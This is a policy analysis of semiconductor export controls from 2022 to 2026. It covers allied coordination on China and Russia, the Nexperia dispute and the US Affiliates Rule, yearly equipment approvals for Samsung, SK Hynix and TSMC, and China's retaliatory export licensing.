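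China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures include machines that no government planned to restrict, so not all of the increase was stockpiling. Chinese companies were also building new plants for older types of chips.

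Stockpiling can delay the effect of a control for years, because the machines last a long time. A chipmaker that normally installs five lithography machines a year might use a year's notice to buy fifteen. It would then have ten in reserve, enough for two more years of expansion. How many it can buy depends on how many the supplier can build and how many other customers are waiting. The reserve is worth less if the supplier's government later restricts servicing and spare parts.

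ASML became much more dependent on China during this period. Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) puts China's earlier share of the company's revenue at about 15 percent, and the CSIS commentary gives 27 percent for 2025. The often-quoted figure of about 40 percent for 2024 covers only machine sales, while the other two also include servicing and upgrades.

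China's share of a company's machine sales can be much larger than its share of total revenue. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of machines, 40 percent of them to China, and earns another $8 billion from servicing, 10 percent of it in China. China then accounts for $8.8 billion of its $28 billion revenue, or 31 percent. China's share can also rise because customers elsewhere buy less, so the increase does not measure stockpiling precisely. It still shows that ASML had a large Chinese market after the first Dutch controls, and therefore more to lose from later ones.

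Allen and Goldston are unsure whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will in the allied countries caused the delay, but they reject missing legal powers as a full explanation. The evidence supports them, since both governments eventually acted under existing laws. The Dutch government later showed that it could act quickly when it published an extension of its controls on 6 September 2024 that took effect the next day. Another extension, published on 15 January 2025, took effect only on 1 April, and the order in the Staatscourant (2025) left licences granted before that date under the old rules.

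### National lists in place of Wassenaar

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace its new unilateral controls if an international regime adopted controls on the same items. The Wassenaar Arrangement was the obvious regime, but Russia was vetoing new entries on its control list. The European Commission questioned whether such regimes could still work in times of serious international tension.

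Governments began adding similar items to their national lists instead, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". The table shows some of the lists that followed the first Japanese and Dutch equipment controls.

| Date | Government | Items added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Germany | Items for chipmaking, including wafer inspection and dry etching equipment |
| September 2024 | Japan | Scanning electron microscopes; technology for an advanced type of transistor |
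| September 2024 | Netherlands | Less advanced immersion DUV machines |
| October 2024 | Netherlands | Items for quantum technology, chips and 3D printing |
| January 2025 | Japan | Proposal for 21 more items, including chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Measuring and testing equipment; software for optimising chip production |

German officials told CSIS that they had added their items to align with the US controls. The German restrictions apply to all countries in theory, but in practice they exempt EU members and other allies. Germany was less willing to help when US officials asked it to block shipments of Zeiss's optical components to China, according to a Bloomberg report of March 2024.

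National lists let governments act without Russia's consent, but they do not provide everything a common regime does. Within the EU, Allen and Goldston found that member states did not consult each other enough and had inconsistent laws. The Commission cannot make a member state refuse an export licence, so a country could adopt the same list as its neighbours and still approve every sale.

Dutch officials had another reason to want common European controls. Rogowsky writes that they did not want the Netherlands to be the only EU country openly restricting exports to China, because China could then retaliate against it alone.

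In September 2025 the EU added lithography, etching and atomic layer deposition equipment to its common export control list. Rogowsky attributes such additions to international consensus, but that is hard to reconcile with Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU may have included items that most Wassenaar members supported but could not formally adopt. In November 2025 the Dutch government withdrew its separate list of October 2024 (Staatscourant 2025), presumably because the EU list now covered much of it. It kept an amended version of its order on advanced chipmaking equipment.

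### Exemptions for countries with their own controls

While the allies were extending their export control lists, the United States was claiming authority over more foreign-made machines. It offered to leave decisions about those machines to allies that introduced their own controls.

In October 2023, the United States first applied a zero de minimis threshold to certain immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. Japan was exempt because it already controlled such machines, but the Netherlands did not yet control two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML therefore needed US permission to sell them to those plants.

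The Dutch extension of September 2024 put both models on the national list, so ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, attributed the decision to growing security risks. The decision also returned control over a Dutch company's sales to Dutch officials. The new requirement was in one way broader than the American one, because it applied to all countries outside the EU and to every kind of plant.

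On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department applied the same approach to many more types of equipment. It added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the FDPR to foreign-made equipment for certain Chinese plants if the equipment contained even one chip made with American technology. The rule exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea was not exempt because US officials decided it lacked equivalent controls, although it could qualify later.

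The exemption changes what an ally gains by introducing controls. Suppose an ally's companies sell $1 billion of equipment a year to the affected plants. Its officials would approve 40 percent of these sales under the ally's own controls. Without those controls, if the US rule applied, American officials would refuse them all.

| | Sales without the US rule | Sales under the US rule |
|---|---|---|
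| Ally has no controls | $1 billion | 0 |
| Ally has its own controls | $400 million | $400 million |

Without the US rule, the ally loses $600 million by introducing controls. Under the rule, introducing controls lets it keep $400 million that it would otherwise lose, and its own officials choose which sales to allow. Its companies also no longer have to worry that a competitor in a country without controls will take the sales they give up, because the US rule covers that competitor too.

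The exemption rewards a country for having controls, but not necessarily for applying them strictly. In the example, the ally could approve 90 percent of the sales and keep $900 million until Washington noticed and ended the exemption. US officials still have to trust the ally's licensing decisions, because they cannot fully observe them. The ally also has to trust Washington to keep the exemption, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 put that in doubt.

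Both exempted allies announced further controls within seven weeks of the December rule. The Netherlands published its extension on 15 January 2025, and Japan proposed its 21 additional items two days later. The timing suggests coordination with Washington, but it does not prove that the exemption was the reason, since US officials and members of Congress had been pressing Japan for months. South Korea had the strongest incentive to introduce controls and had already changed its law, but it had not followed the two countries by March 2025. Allen and Goldston attribute its general caution to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation.

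The exemption does not reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation or compensate allies for the sales their companies give up. Park argues that the United States has to offset such losses to keep its allies cooperating, because the controls cost some of them much more than others.

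## The coalition against Russia since 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the US government restricted exports of chips, chipmaking machines and many other goods to Russia. The 27 EU members and five other countries committed to similar rules at the outset. Within six weeks the coalition had 38 members, including the United States. The Netherlands and Japan took much longer to follow the rules on China that the United States introduced later that year.

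### How the coalition formed

The United States began requiring a licence for every item on its control list going to Russia or Belarus. According to Casey, officials review applications under a policy of denial, which leaves even less room for approval than a presumption of denial. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also created two versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), one covering foreign-made goods for Russia and Belarus as a whole and the other covering foreign-made goods for Russian military customers.

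Countries that promised "substantially similar" controls under their own laws were exempt from both. The dates below come from BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) and from legal summaries by the National Law Review and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

| Exemption | Countries added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 32 |
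| March 2022 | South Korea | 33 |
| April 2022 | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland | 37 |
| February 2023 | Taiwan | 38 |

The U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland* explains that these countries' own laws have the same effect as the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Their governments also provide police and customs officers and advise their own exporters, which the U.S. government could not do for them.

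Members also get a more lenient de minimis calculation, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022). Suppose a $10 million machine contains $3 million of American parts that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. If a Turkish company sells it to Russia, the controlled content is 30 percent, above the 25 percent threshold, and the seller needs a US licence. If a German company sells it, those parts do not count toward the threshold, and German and EU rules govern the sale.

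The allies' "substantially similar" controls still differed in coverage. For industrial and luxury goods outside the main control list, Washington neither used the FDPR nor formally coordinated with its allies. Casey cites a 2022 study of the product categories that the EU or the United States had restricted. About half were on both lists, 31 percent only on the EU list and 19 percent only on the US list. The allies spent the first year bringing these lists closer.

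### The common list of priority goods

The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom also drew up a list of the goods that Russia most wanted for its weapons. The list had 38 entries in July 2023 and 50 by February 2024, when BIS published its *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024).

| Tier | Goods | Reason or use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processors, memory and other chips | Needed for precision-guided weapons; Russia lacks domestic production; few makers worldwide |
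| 2 | Network equipment, radio navigation, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers coalition products |
| 3.A | Transistors, diodes, cameras, power converters | Used in weapons; more suppliers worldwide |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical and navigation instruments | Mechanical and other weapons parts |
| 4.A | Chipmaking machines, circuit boards, test instruments | Making and testing electronics |
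| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Precision manufacturing |

The entries are customs codes, whereas the Wassenaar list describes goods by technical performance. Customs officers and banks can therefore recognise a suspicious shipment without testing the product. But one code covers every processor, from a washing machine's controller to a server chip, so they also have to deal with a great many harmless shipments.

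### Why agreement came more easily than over China

The invasion gave the allies a common and immediate reason to act. Ukrainian forces were finding foreign components in Russian missiles and drones, so the allies did not have to agree on how a chip plant might affect a future military balance.

The chip industry also had few sales to lose in Russia. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in February 2022 that Russia bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips. In the Kyiv School of Economics study *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that even before the war, Russia took a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods, while China took a large share.

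The allies' small losses explain their agreement on chip controls better than their agreement on sanctions as a whole. EU trade in goods with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow*, so European governments accepted large costs once they considered the threat serious enough. However, Risinger and colleagues found that the countries that had depended most on selling priority goods to Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden) were generally slower to cut their exports and more likely to redirect them to Russia's customs-union partners. Several of these countries' governments were nonetheless among Moscow's harshest critics.

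### What Russia could still import

Direct sales from most European members fell almost immediately, while South Korea and Taiwan kept exporting meaningful amounts until early 2023. Russia's total imports of priority goods dropped to well under half their earlier level, then partly recovered in late 2022 as Chinese companies sold more. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, put China's share at 75–85 percent, up from 25–30 percent before the war. They conclude that total imports have not returned to pre-war levels, despite the needs of a war economy.

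China's share of Russia's imports can rise even as its sales to Russia fall. In one category, parts for radar, transmitters and displays, China's share grew from 39 to 81 percent while the value of its exports fell by more than half. Russia's total imports in that category must therefore have fallen by more than three-quarters.

Chips were harder for Russia to replace than bearings and optical parts, supplies of which probably fell little. Russia bought about $20 million of Tier 1 goods a month from the Netherlands in 2021 and $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong later became the largest source, but its monthly sales did not reach the earlier Dutch level, and some of the chips were probably Western products resold at a markup.

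Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, the United Arab Emirates reports none by product, and sellers have reasons to hide their transactions, so the researchers expect their totals to be too low. The Swedish research centre SCEEUS separately estimates, in *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*, that Chinese exports of priority goods to Russia totalled $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, about 7 percent less than a year earlier.

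### The price premium

By 2025 Russia was paying Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers paid for priority goods. Across all suppliers, however, its premium over the world price stayed below 50 percent for most of the war.

Both figures can be right because they have different baselines. Suppose Chinese companies sell a part for $1 to most customers and $4 to Russia, while more expensive versions from other countries raise the world average to $3. Russia then pays 300 percent above the usual Chinese price but only 33 percent above the world average. In the actual data, cheaper purchases from non-Chinese suppliers also lower the overall premium.

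Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the whole premium. Russia already paid one in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products or smaller quantities. The evidence is most persuasive for machine tools, which Russia used to buy mainly from coalition countries. As Russia turned to China in 2022–23, the premium on Chinese machines rose quickly, before settling near 300 percent in 2025. Machine tools are also the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began, so the higher price did not stop it from expanding its factories.

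### Enforcement since 2025

The coalition's rules remained in force, and Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) lists the US licence requirements that still applied in December 2025. By then, governments had turned much of their attention to countries outside the coalition. Financial pressure had already proved effective in India, whose monthly sales of Tier 3.A electronics to Russia fell from $137 million in August 2024 to $7 million in September, after the US reportedly warned Indian banks. Washington could threaten "secondary sanctions", which penalise foreign banks for dealing with Russia's arms industry. Risinger and colleagues also see Indian and Russian efforts to balance their trade as a lesser cause of the fall.

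In April 2026 the EU used its anti-circumvention tool against a whole country, Kyrgyzstan, for the first time. According to the National Law Review's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package* (2026), Kyrgyzstan's imports of controlled EU goods had risen about 800 percent from pre-war levels, and its re-exports of them to Russia about 1,200 percent. Percentages this large can result from a very small base, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale diversion of coalition exports through Russia's customs-union partners.

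The same package froze the assets of Yangjie, a Chinese chip supplier to the car and defence industries, but Europe found Chinese suppliers far harder to give up than Russian chip customers. Mondaq's *EU Adopts “Mini” Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026) reports that less than two months later the EU let companies apply for permission to wind down their contracts with Yangjie until the end of 2026, because the listing had disrupted supply chains.

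The EU also struggled to act together. Hungarian and Slovak vetoes had delayed the April package, according to Mondaq's *Deadlock Broken* (2026). In November, the European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that direct exports of the goods Russia's military needed most had largely stopped. But national authorities enforced the rules unevenly, so companies could move their business to a member state with weaker checks. The European Commission had passed on only 10 percent of 2,600 whistleblower reports for follow-up.

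### Russian processors made in Taiwan

Before the war, two Moscow companies, Baikal Electronics and MCST, designed processors for Russian computers and servers. Neither had a plant that could make them, so both ordered the chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Baikal's desktop processor used a 28 nm process, and the newest designs from both companies used 16 nm.

TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers within days of the invasion. In May 2022 the British government sanctioned both designers. The sanctions also cut Baikal off from new designs by Arm, the British company whose processor cores it used. Russian engineers still had their existing designs but could not legally have them made at an advanced plant in a coalition country.

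Russia's best domestic option for making chips was Mikron in Zelenograd, a city near Moscow that was the centre of Soviet chipmaking. Its most advanced process in regular production is 90 nm, which leading chipmakers introduced around 2004. Mikron bought the technology from the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics before the first Western sanctions of 2014. A neighbouring company, Angstrem-T, bought used equipment from AMD for a similar process but went bankrupt in 2019.

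A plant like Mikron's cannot make a 16 nm design at 90 nm without engineers greatly simplifying it. The same circuit would cover about thirty times the area if dimensions followed these trade names exactly. Mikron had already made a simpler chip for MCST, a two-core processor running at 300 megahertz, whereas MCST's newest design for TSMC had sixteen cores running at 2,000 megahertz. Mikron's processes are more useful for bank cards, power control and simple controllers, including military ones.

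### The 350 nm lithography tool and later plans

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre and Planar, a Belarusian company that had made such machines in Soviet times, developed a lithography tool for 350 nm features. In May 2024 Vasily Shpak, Russia's deputy industry minister, said the first machine was being tested. The centre announced in March 2025 that the machine was complete. It handles wafers up to 200 millimetres across and uses a solid-state laser instead of the mercury lamps used in older machines.

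Chipmakers elsewhere reached 350 nm in the mid-1990s. The tool gives Russia a domestic machine for making simple chips, but it cannot replace the imported machines on Mikron's 90 nm line. The next step, a practical 130 nm tool, needs a shorter wavelength, with a different laser, lenses and resist, because the smallest possible half-pitch with 365 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.65 is 140 nm.

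| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography tool | 2024 | Tests in 2024, completion in March 2025 |
| 130 nm lithography tool | 2026 | Still in development in March 2025 |
| 28 nm and 14 nm chips, announced by the industry ministry in 2023 | 2027 and 2030 | Finest regular process 90 nm in 2025 |
| Lithography for 7 nm chips, announced by a Nizhny Novgorod institute in 2022 | Prototype in 2024, full machine in 2028 | A 2025 roadmap from a related institute puts tools for chips below 10 nm in 2033–2036 |

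Russia's targets are inconsistent, because even if the 130 nm tool arrived on time, it could not make the 28 nm chips planned for a year later. The plan for 28 nm chips depended on foreign machines, which the coalition refuses to sell. The 2025 roadmap proposes EUV machines that use 11.2 nm light, generated with xenon instead of tin. The first, due between 2026 and 2028, would process about five wafers an hour, while ASML's machines process well over a hundred.

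### What Russia lacks

China buys more chips than any other country, so a new Chinese supplier can find customers at home. Sales in Russia are too small to cover much development. If a lithography tool costs $50 million to develop and Russian plants need ten, the maker has to recover $5 million on each machine. If it sold 500, it would have to recover only $100,000 on each.

The difference in production is just as large. In 2022 Mikron planned to double its output from about 3,000 wafers a month. By 2025 SMIC could process about a million a month, measured in wafers of the same 200-millimetre size. Engineers learn to raise yield by running wafers and correcting faults, so they learn more slowly at a small plant.

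China has toolmakers such as AMEC and NAURA that already sell to working plants, while Russian companies could make only about 12 percent of the roughly 400 kinds of machine their chip industry used, according to figures reported in 2024 with a government support programme. Russia has good physicists and chip designers but fewer people experienced in running modern plants, and the war reduced the wider pool of technical workers. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country, though most of them did not work on chips.

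Chinese supply also weakens the case for making components in Russia. A Russian manufacturer that can buy a Chinese component today has little reason to wait years for a Russian one that may cost more and work less well. Even at four times the usual price, importing may cost less than domestic production, as it would have for East Germany's megabit chip. The premium on Chinese goods is smallest in Tiers 1 and 2, which include chips. The Russian government can subsidise local products or require state buyers to choose them, but Russian designers and toolmakers still lose the ordinary customers who would help fund the next model.

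Dependence on China gives the Russian government a security reason to keep funding its own chip industry, especially for processors. Chinese sales have not replaced the processors that the coalition used to supply, and these are the chips Russian plants are least able to make.

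## Allied companies caught by unilateral rules in 2025

Countries that joined the coalition against Russia knew in advance how to stay exempt from the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR). In 2025, the US Commerce Department unilaterally made two changes that affected companies from allied countries. It extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which caught Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It also withdrew the standing permissions that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had used to bring American equipment into their plants in China.

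### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies named on it and their branches. A legally separate subsidiary could buy American goods unless the Commerce Department listed it too. The department explained in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by founding new firms abroad, which it then had to add in one rule after another.

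The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm if two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of it, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The rule also applies through chains of ownership, so if a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, the rule covers C, although the listed company's indirect share of C is only a quarter. A 49 percent stake does not trigger the rule, but sellers must treat it as a warning sign and investigate.

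According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), a subsidiary also comes under the FDPR if any of its listed owners does. A Chinese chipmaker with a Footnote 5 designation could therefore no longer use a new subsidiary to buy the foreign-made machines that Washington denied the parent.

### Nexperia and its Chinese owner

Nexperia makes simple chips such as transistors, which carmakers use in airbags, lighting and power systems. It grew out of the Dutch company Philips and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which the US government put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule extended the same restrictions to Nexperia, although a temporary licence delayed them by two months. The company called the rule "too broad and too heavy‑handed" (van Gerven, 2025, *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*).

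Nexperia processes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. More than 70 percent of its chips pass through China, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). The European plants and the Chinese one depend on each other to deliver a finished product.

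Managers at Nexperia had disagreed about Chinese control since 2023. DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) describes a plan by Dutch and European managers, backed by the economics ministry, to create an independent supervisory board, bring in a Western shareholder and eventually list the company. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, rejected this as "unacceptable" and dismissed several Dutch managers. He also had Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed, which judges later found "bordered on recklessness".

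### The Dutch order and China's export ban

On 30 September 2025, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. For up to a year, his order let him block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or continuity. The Netherlands also screens investments in sensitive technology, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the screening law requires companies to report a change of control or a new holder of significant influence, and Wingtech had bought Nexperia years earlier.

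The next day several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate. In early October the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

China imposed its countermeasure on 4 October, eight days before the Dutch order became public. It required a licence for every delivery from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which make around 50 billion chips a year. Licensing was so slow and unpredictable that it had much the same effect as a ban. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other carmakers halted some production, and Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might soon have to close factories.

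Carmakers could not simply buy similar chips elsewhere, because replacements must first pass demanding reliability tests. If a $30,000 car contains 200 Nexperia chips at five cents each, the manufacturer cannot finish it without those $10 worth of parts. The supplier's government can therefore do damage far out of proportion to the lost sales. European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026, according to Tan.

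The American and Chinese presidents settled the immediate crisis on 30 October 2025. Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and Beijing agreed to suspend restrictions on rare earths and to allow exports of Nexperia's chips from China. The Dutch government was not a party to the deal. Karremans said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) that China and the United States had informed the Netherlands of it.

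The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the suspension in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). On 19 November Karremans suspended his own order, although Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. A Volt member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, pointed out that Karremans had told The Guardian less than a week earlier that he would do it all again.

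### Did the US rule cause the Dutch order?

CSIS claims that US pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule led "in part" to the Dutch intervention. The Chinese government goes further, saying the Dutch acted under US pressure. Karremans rejected this in DutchNews.nl (2025): "It is absolutely not the case that we acted under American pressure". He wrote in a letter to parliament of 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that he had acted without consulting or taking instructions from any country.

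The timing is the most obvious reason to doubt him. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (Van Gerven, 2025) notes that the order came one day after it became clear that the US restrictions would cover Nexperia. But Dutch officials had expected the restrictions for months, and the ministry had warned the company about them in early June.

According to minutes quoted in the October court ruling, US officials told their Dutch counterparts on 12 June that Zhang's position was "problematic" and that he would almost certainly have to be replaced. Tan, citing court documents, reports that Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption if it removed him. The Dutch government therefore knew more than three months in advance that Washington wanted Zhang replaced. The government also acknowledged in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that "from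 day one" of its talks with China it had wanted an exemption for Nexperia from the US rule.

Karremans's denial concerns instructions and consultation about the order itself, so none of this contradicts it. He also had a domestic reason to act. In a second letter, dated 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs accused Zhang of moving production equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled, and of planning to close or shrink the European sites once the transfer had progressed far enough. By the ministry's account, Europe would soon have lost Nexperia's wafer production even if the United States had never changed its rules.

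The Amsterdam Court of Appeal supported part of this account. In its statement of 11 February 2026, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found valid reasons to doubt how Zhang had run the company and said that the minister's order had played no role in its decision. The decision is not a fully independent check on the minister's version, because the state had joined the case and supported the directors' requests, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed in a letter of 3 December 2025. The court had also not yet decided whether there had been mismanagement.

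The court's statement points to a less direct connection with the US rule. The judges saw indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", without internal consultation. Nexperia stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that Zhang's lawyer told the court about "Project Rainbow", a plan to sell the European factories to make the company less likely to end up on a US blacklist.

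The expected US restrictions thus seem to have encouraged the conduct that the Dutch government then stopped. The rule probably made the conflict worse and hastened the intervention, but CSIS is right to say "in part", because the dispute over Chinese control was almost two years old by then and no published document shows that Washington asked for the order.

### What happened when the suspension ran out

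The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US and China would extend their trade truce by two months. On 5 November the Commerce Department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the truce's new end date, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The department gave no separate reason for the extension, left the public comments it had received for later rulemaking and did not say whether it would change the rule.

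If the rule returns in January, it will still cover Nexperia despite the Dutch authorities' actions. The rule depends on who owns a company, not who controls it. Although the administrator exercises most of the votes, the Enterprise Chamber stressed that Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns the shares.

Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials will look for buyers of a majority or minority stake. A sale could free Nexperia from the rule, but only if Wingtech sold more than half of the company. Otherwise, Nexperia would need an exemption from Washington.

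Nexperia has split in two. Its Chinese arm complained that headquarters had stopped sending wafers, and headquarters replied that the Chinese arm was ignoring instructions. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that the Chinese subsidiary now produces 12-inch wafers. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

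In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) notes that Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent that year. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

Karremans had defended his order partly as a way to preserve the mutual dependence between Nexperia's European and Asian plants. If Nexperia's allegations are true, the dispute has instead helped create a Chinese competitor that can do without European wafers.

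### Yearly approvals for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Their plants use American equipment that the October 2022 rules restricted. Washington first gave the Korean companies temporary exemptions. In October 2023 it made their plants "validated end users", which can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. This status had no end date, and TSMC's plant later received it too.

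On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their validated end-user status at the end of the year. This status let them bring American chipmaking equipment into their plants in China without individual licences. A few days later TSMC reported that its Nanjing plant would also lose the status. The department called it a loophole because no American-owned plant in China had it. The department intended to approve what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades. By the start of 2026 all three companies had approvals for that year.

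CSIS also mentions one-year waivers that let the two Korean companies import foreign DUV machines. It connects them with China's December 2025 domestic-equipment requirement but does not say which government grants them. They may be the American approvals. If China grants separate waivers, the plants depend on yearly decisions by both governments.

Chipmakers need several years to recover the cost of new equipment, so a yearly approval makes investment riskier even if officials renew it every time. Suppose an upgrade costs $500 million and would earn $150 million a year for five years. Approval for the first year is certain, but production ends permanently if officials refuse any renewal. With an 80 percent chance of renewal each year, the plant has only a 64 percent chance of operating in the third year.

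| Chance of renewal each year | Expected income over five years | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $750 million | +$250 million |
| 80% | $504 million | +$4 million |
| 70% | $416 million | −$84 million |

Delivery times add to the problem. If a machine takes a year to build, a company that orders one in June does not yet have the approval it will need to receive it. The company can order early, stockpile spare parts or invest in another country. Washington may want the last of these, since it does not want advanced production in China to grow. But a plant manager who cannot be sure of getting American parts next year also has a reason to try Chinese tools.

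The withdrawal reduces the value of other American promises to the South Korean government. To earn the FDPR exemption that Washington offered in December 2024, South Korea would have to give up sales and risk Chinese retaliation, and it could not easily undo either. But Washington showed in 2025 that it can end a standing permission with four months' notice.

American officials can reply that a permanent permission is hard to justify when technology and the security situation change quickly. A yearly review also lets them check what a plant is doing. They could have done much of this with a longer approval, such as one lasting five years unless the company broke its conditions.

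### China's means of pressure

The Chinese government can put pressure on allied countries by restricting materials and components that their industries cannot quickly replace.

| Date | Measure | Connection with US or allied controls |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and in optical equipment | Announced three days after the Dutch government published its first order on chipmaking equipment |
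| December 2024 | Ban on exports of both metals to the United States, since suspended | Announced the day after the US rules of 2 December |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, among other things | Followed new US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Followed the Dutch order |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, which also covered some products made abroad with Chinese material | Suspended in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
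| April 2026 | Regulations on industrial and supply-chain security | Combine export controls and measures against foreign sanctions in one framework |

China required licences for gallium and germanium exports to every country, but the timing suggests this was a warning to the Netherlands and its partners. China's wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 resembled the American foreign direct product rule (FDPR) in that they also covered some goods made abroad.

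Licences also let Chinese officials treat each company differently. After the truce, Nexperia's customers could apply individually for exemptions from the export restrictions. A government whose carmakers are waiting for such exemptions has to consider how Beijing will react to its decisions. CSIS expects the April 2026 regulations to make retaliation easier, and warns that the Netherlands is exposed because its advanced manufacturers rely on Chinese imports.

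These measures also hurt China. In his November letter, Karremans wrote that the dispute had a large impact on both Chinese and European industry, and the Chinese plant needed wafers from Europe. Export bans also give foreign buyers a reason to find another supplier, as Japan's restrictions did for South Korean chipmakers buying hydrogen fluoride.

### Speed against evasion, and who pays for it

The case for acting alone is that it gives the targets less time to prepare than they had in 2023, when they stockpiled Dutch and Japanese machines. Founding a subsidiary takes even less time than installing a lithography machine. EU governments have no Entity List, so they could not have copied an ownership rule that extends one, and Washington might have waited years for a joint measure.

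Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that this speed leaves allies to face Chinese retaliation alone and that they will eventually stop cooperating. He proposes regular consultation before rules change and a promise of collective retaliation. Under that promise, for instance, the allies would have jointly restricted exports of machine tools, chemical ingredients and aircraft parts if China had cut off Nexperia's chips. He admits that this works only if every member takes part. China could also respond with tighter controls on rare earths, which had already helped persuade the United States to suspend its own rule.

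Dutch officials had known since June what Washington was planning, so consultation alone would not have prevented the crisis. They lacked an agreement on what the allies would do if China retaliated against one of them.

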